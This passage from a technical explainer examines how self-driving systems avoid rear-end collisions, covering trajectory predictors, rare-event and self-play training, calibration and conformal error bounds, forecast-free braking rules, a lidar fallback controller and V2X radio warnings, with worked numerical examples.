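A scene counted as failed if the car collided, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. The published count doesn't separate the three, so collisions may have fallen by less than total failures did. The way the car chose its path also affects braking. The software sampled 128 possible paths and picked the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress. If six of the 128 paths brake hard because the lead vehicle might stop, the software picks one of the other 122. It repeats the choice every 0.1 s, but it chooses hard braking only once most of the paths include it.

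Jeon and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern in smaller networks. They trained a network by imitation on up to 80,000 nine-second scenes (about 200 hours), but its driving improved little after about 20,000 scenes. With more data, the network's internal signals gave less weight to distant vehicles, but they did not clearly separate nearby vehicles that were getting closer from those moving away, which is the difference that matters most for a rear-end collision.

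### Training on rare events

Most recorded driving is uneventful, so adding more of it teaches a network little about emergency stops. Researchers can instead show it rare events more often. *Apollo World* (2026), which builds simulated traffic from recorded driving, used about 712 million ordinary frames and 504 million frames with interactions between road users, and sampled the less common behaviour more often.

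*SAIL* (2026) identifies rare events by the size of the prediction error, the risk of collision and the state of the vehicle. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) finds the vehicles whose paths a predictor forecasts badly, generates realistic variations of those paths and adds them to the predictor's training data. This halved the rate of extreme errors in an established predictor, QCNet, and kept its accuracy on ordinary cases.

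Giving rare events extra weight in training can distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose a lead vehicle brakes hard in one case in 1,000, and the training data repeats each such case 20 times. Hard braking then makes up about 2 per cent of the training cases, and the network will predict it at about that rate unless engineers correct for it. A planner that relied on these forecasts would slow down for emergency stops about 20 times as often as it should, bringing back the problem of needless braking.

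Recordings of good drivers also don't show what to do when braking has started late, because good drivers brake in time. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) addressed this by letting a network practise in a simulator, where copies of one network drive all the vehicles in a world made of plain boxes. A simpler "teacher" network, which is given every vehicle's exact position, first learned to drive by trial and error. The main network then learned from camera-like views to copy the teacher in the situations that its own driving led to, including bad ones. Finally, the researchers adapted the part that processes images to real camera pictures.

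The self-play network was compared with the same design trained to imitate human driving. In one published example, the lead vehicle slows to a stop. The imitation-trained network keeps its speed and hits it, while the self-play network slows down and steers around it. On HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets, the self-play network scored 38.5 and the imitation-trained network scored 35.7. Their average collision speeds were 1.95 m/s and 5.27 m/s, respectively.

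The self-play network did not do better on every test. In HUGSIM's hardest scenes the imitation-trained network scored 32.5 against its 21.6, which Rowe and colleagues attribute to the imitation-trained network driving fast enough to outrun vehicles that were trying to hit it. On the NAVSIM benchmark, a simpler self-play version that outputs a single path had a time-to-collision score of 88.4 from normal starting positions, against 95.6 for its imitation-trained counterpart. The two scored almost the same from disturbed starting positions. Training in a simulator that shows only boxes also can't teach a network about debris, bad weather or poor light.

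Reinforcement learning can reduce collisions without improving average displacement error, the usual prediction score. In *Apollo World*, a first round of retraining in simulation only lowered the rate of collisions involving the ego vehicle on ordinary scenes from 0.34 to 0.32 per cent. Reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.07 per cent, although the average displacement error rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 m. In dense traffic the collision rate was still between 2.1 and 15.6 per cent, depending on the level of aggressiveness. Such training needs a lot of computing. In *CLEAR* (2026), reinforcement learning for a driving network failed with 256 samples per update, and results improved steadily as the number rose to 4,096.

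### Calibration and guaranteed error bounds

A predictor is calibrated if the paths it gives a 10 per cent chance happen about 10 per cent of the time. To check this, engineers can collect, for example, 2,000 forecasts that gave the lead vehicle a 10 per cent chance of stopping. If it stopped in 400 of them, it stopped 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as forecast.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, reports that calibration has received little attention. Current predictors often have too little confidence in their forecasts in familiar scenes and too much in new or complicated ones, where a wrong forecast is most likely. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) tested how calibration affects planning, using recordings of pedestrians. Large improvements in calibration raised the planner's success rate, but small ones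 made no noticeable difference. The planner also took longer and travelled further because it kept clear of a larger area around each person.

Engineers can also attach an error bound to a forecast by a method called conformal prediction. Here is how it could work for a lead vehicle's position two seconds ahead:

1. Collect 99 recorded cases that the predictor has not trained on.
2. In each case, measure how much closer the lead vehicle ended up than the predictor forecast.
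3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 4 m.
4. On the road, plan as if the lead vehicle will be 4 m closer than forecast.

If the new case comes from the same mix of traffic as the 99, the bound holds at least 90 per cent of the time. For N cases and an allowed failure rate δ, the bound is the error at position (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, with the errors in ascending order. This guarantee doesn't depend on how good the predictor is, but a bad predictor gets a large margin. With 99 cases, a 99 per cent bound uses the largest error, and a 99.9 per cent bound needs at least 999 cases.

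In the running example, with 25 m between two cars at 20 m/s, a 4 m margin uses up 0.2 s of the 1.25 s available. It also gives little protection against an emergency stop, because a lead vehicle that brakes at 6 m/s² for two seconds ends up 12 m behind where a constant-speed forecast places it, three times the margin. The 90 per cent figure is an average over all cases, so if hard braking makes up 1 per cent of them, the bound can fail every time the lead vehicle brakes hard and still hold in 90 per cent of cases overall.

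The guarantee also depends on future traffic resembling the calibration data. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) treats each whole drive as one case because moments within a drive are similar. Its bound still assumes that new drives are like the earlier ones, so a car calibrated in a dry city loses the guarantee in snow.

Within those limits, the method brought the actual coverage of highway forecasts close to the 95 per cent target in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026). Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) reached 91.3 per cent coverage against a target of 90 per cent in *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*. Their system warned drivers 2.8 s ahead on average, with a false alarm rate of 8.2 per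 cent. That rate may be tolerable for a warning chime, but not for hard braking. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) applies the same idea to the measured distance to the lead vehicle, so the margin covers errors in sensing as well as in forecasting.

### One network from sensors to driving

Supporters of end-to-end networks argue that separate stages throw information away. A tracker that passes on only a box and a speed discards the brake lights, the nose dipping under braking, and the uncertainty in its estimates. Rowe and colleagues add that an end-to-end network trains directly on the quality of the driving, not on intermediate scores. Baniodeh and colleagues give some support to the claim about lost information, since they list their simple scene description among the likely causes of their error floor. End-to-end networks also seem to improve with more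 training data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study in which each doubling of the data gave roughly the same improvement, both on recordings and in closed-loop driving.

Training the whole system together doesn't remove the losses, though. When Rowe and colleagues adapted their network to real images, they made its internal description of each real picture match its description of the simulated version. Without that step, the HUGSIM score of the single-path version fell from 33.2 to 18.5, although the planning part was unchanged. A poor description of the surroundings can therefore worsen driving within a single network, much as a bad track does when one module passes it to another.

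Such a loss is harder to find inside a network. Jeon and colleagues read their networks' forecasts with classifiers that could only place a vehicle in one of 64 squares, each 12.5 m on a side. After one second of braking at 6 m/s², a lead vehicle is 3 m behind where it would be at steady speed, so the two positions usually fall in the same square. The method can reveal that a network has overlooked a vehicle, but not that the network's estimate of the vehicle's speed lags by 2 m/s.

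Their networks had also learned habits that would not show up in a driving score. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles from the scenes, the cars left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. The networks evidently relied on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding collisions.

Waymo trains its stages together and passes rich internal signals between them, but the network also outputs explicit objects that engineers and software can check, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes pure end-to-end driving as a "black box" risk. It says the company adds a separate onboard layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo gives no figures for how often this layer intervenes or how the car would drive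 without it. Waymo says the explicit objects make the checking possible, but if the layer uses only those objects, it would also miss a stopped vehicle that the network never reports.

### Braking without a forecast

The simplest safeguard is to brake for anything solid in the car's path, regardless of its predicted motion. This rule might have helped in the Zoox crash.

A braking rule that ignores forecasts can make a car brake for vehicles that are about to leave its lane. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a car that has slowed to 5 m/s to turn off and will clear the lane in two seconds. A planner that uses this forecast can hold its speed and still be 10 m behind when the lane clears. A rule that ignores the forecast has to allow for the car stopping in the lane, which would take only about 2 m at 6 m/s². With about 32 m to stop in, the ego vehicle must either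 brake at 3.5 m/s² immediately or wait no more than 0.9 s and brake at 6 m/s². Either way, it brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind has to react.

A related rule sets the following distance based on the hardest braking the lead vehicle could plausibly manage. The table applies the safe-distance formula at 20 m/s, assuming the ego vehicle takes 1 s to respond, does not accelerate during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The last column also assumes that all cars are 5 m long and keep exactly this gap.

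| Lead vehicle's braking that the car plans for | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 20 m | 2,880 |
| 8 m/s² | 28 m | 2,160 |
| 10 m/s² | 33 m | 1,880 |

Planning for braking at 10 m/s² instead of 6 m/s² cuts lane capacity by about a third. It also causes unnecessary braking. If another car merges 20 m ahead at the same speed, the rule requires the ego vehicle to slow down, even though the gap isn't closing.

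Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, replace worst-case planning with a conformal bound based on samples of how lead vehicles accelerate and brake. They use it to limit the ego vehicle's acceleration so that it stays safe for a set time with a chosen probability. This limit was on average 5.9 m/s² higher than under worst-case planning, enough to turn braking at 4 m/s² into gentle acceleration. In 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97 per cent met the safety target, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 85 per cent.

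Lee and colleagues' guarantee depends on the doubtful assumption that the lead vehicle's acceleration at each time step is independent of the step before. Under that assumption, if one step in 100 brings hard braking, ten such steps in a row almost never happen. But a real driver who brakes hard usually keeps braking until the car has stopped or the danger has passed, so the model gives almost no probability to the emergency stop that the bound is supposed to cover. By their formulas, the method also needs more than 19,000 samples to guarantee, with 85 per cent confidence, a 90 per cent chance of staying safe over ten steps.

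### A lidar backup for sudden braking

In *A LiDAR-Driven Fallback Longitudinal Controller for Safer Following in Sudden Braking Scenarios*, Sabry, Del Re and colleagues (2025) designed a backup controller for when the main system fails. It needs only the lidar distance to the lead vehicle and the ego vehicle's own speed. It uses no forecast, no estimate of the lead vehicle's speed and no timestamps, so clock errors between sensors can't affect it.

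The controller aims for a gap of 6 m, plus one second of travel, plus a margin that grows with speed. Above 20 km/h this comes to 6 m plus 1.4 s of travel. The commanded acceleration depends on x, the actual gap minus the target gap in metres:

acceleration = x (1 − cos(πx / 11))

The formula's result is almost zero near the target gap, which keeps the ride smooth. It gives 0.04 m/s² of braking if the gap is 1 m too short and about 1 m/s² if it is 3 m too short. A multiplier then strengthens the braking. If the gap shrinks by 0.3 m or more between two readings, the controller switches to a sharper curve for emergencies.

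Sabry and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator behind a lead vehicle that braked suddenly at 6 m/s². They compared it with an ordinary controller designed to receive the lead vehicle's speed by radio.

| Top speed | Backup's target gap | Backup controller | Ordinary controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 18 m | Stops 3.8 m behind | Stops 7.9 m behind |
| 50 km/h | 25 m | Stops 4 m behind | Stops 1.2 m behind |
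| 70 km/h | 33 m | Stops 2.3 m behind | Collides |
| 90 km/h | 41 m | Collides | Collides at higher speed |

The backup performed well given how little information it had, but most of its safety came from the long gap. Assuming it started each test at its target gap and could brake as hard as the lead vehicle, each of the three successful stops used as much of the gap as a delay of 1.5 to 1.7 s would have. That is about a human driver's reaction time. The design explains much of this. The controller hardly brakes until the gap is several metres too short, and at 20 readings a second the emergency curve needs a closing speed of 6 m/s, which takes a second to build up behind a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s².

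The tests did not include another car merging into the gap. At 20 m/s the target gap is 34 m, which is long enough to make merging likely. A car that merged 15 m ahead would leave the gap 19 m too short, and the sudden drop in distance would also trigger the emergency curve. The controller would then brake hard even if the merging car were pulling away.

The backup is also not fully independent, because it relies on a lidar detector to find the lead vehicle. Suppose the main system misses one dangerous situation in 1,000 and the backup misses one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss the same situation about once in 100,000. If half of the main system's misses come from failures of a shared detector that make the backup miss too, both miss about once in 2,000.

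### Warnings by radio

Sensors and forecasts both work poorly when the lead vehicle hides the cause of the braking. Radio messages between vehicles, usually called V2X, can still reach the cars behind it. A car that brakes hard broadcasts a warning, and cars further back receive it before the vehicle in front of them has slowed.

Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, simulated a motorway with traffic at 130 km/h, where one vehicle suddenly brakes at 9 m/s². In the simulation, people drive all the cars and take 2.5 s to respond without a warning and 0.75 s with one. Sensors add 0.1 s to detect the braking, and radio adds about 0.01 to 0.11 s.

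Sensor and radio warnings are therefore about equally fast for the car directly behind, but radio is faster for cars further back. If the first of three cars brakes and the others have only sensors, the third driver responds after about 1.7 s, because the second car has to slow down first. With radio in all three, the third driver responds after about 0.8 s, and at 130 km/h the car travels about 32 m less before then.

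This works only if both the braking car and the receiving car have a radio, whereas sensors work even if only one car has them. If 20 per cent of cars have a radio, only 4 per cent of pairs can communicate.

| Equipment | Share of cars needed to halve collisions |
|---|---|
| Sensors and radio | 45% |
| Radio only | 55% |
| Sensors only | 66% |

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues note that more than 30 per cent of the world's cars already have driver assistance sensors, while radio is only starting to appear. In their more realistic forecasts, radio adds a substantial benefit once 20 to 30 per cent of cars carry it.

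The benefit depends heavily on the assumed 2.5 s reaction time. With the more common assumption of 1.5 s, fewer cars would crash without warnings, so there would be fewer crashes to prevent. A driverless car also doesn't need an alert to start braking, so it would gain only from warnings about vehicles its sensors can't detect. Those warnings could still give it more than a second of extra time when the lead vehicle's human driver is slow to react.

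Radio warnings don't require a longer gap, but they can cause false braking. A position error of 3 m is enough to place the sender in the wrong lane, and the lead vehicle may steer around the hazard without slowing. The simulation included lost messages but no false messages or wrong positions. A car could limit the harm from false braking by braking gently on a radio message alone and braking hard only when its own sensors confirm the hazard. This would lose part of the time saved, but the driver behind would get an earlier sign that traffic is slowing.
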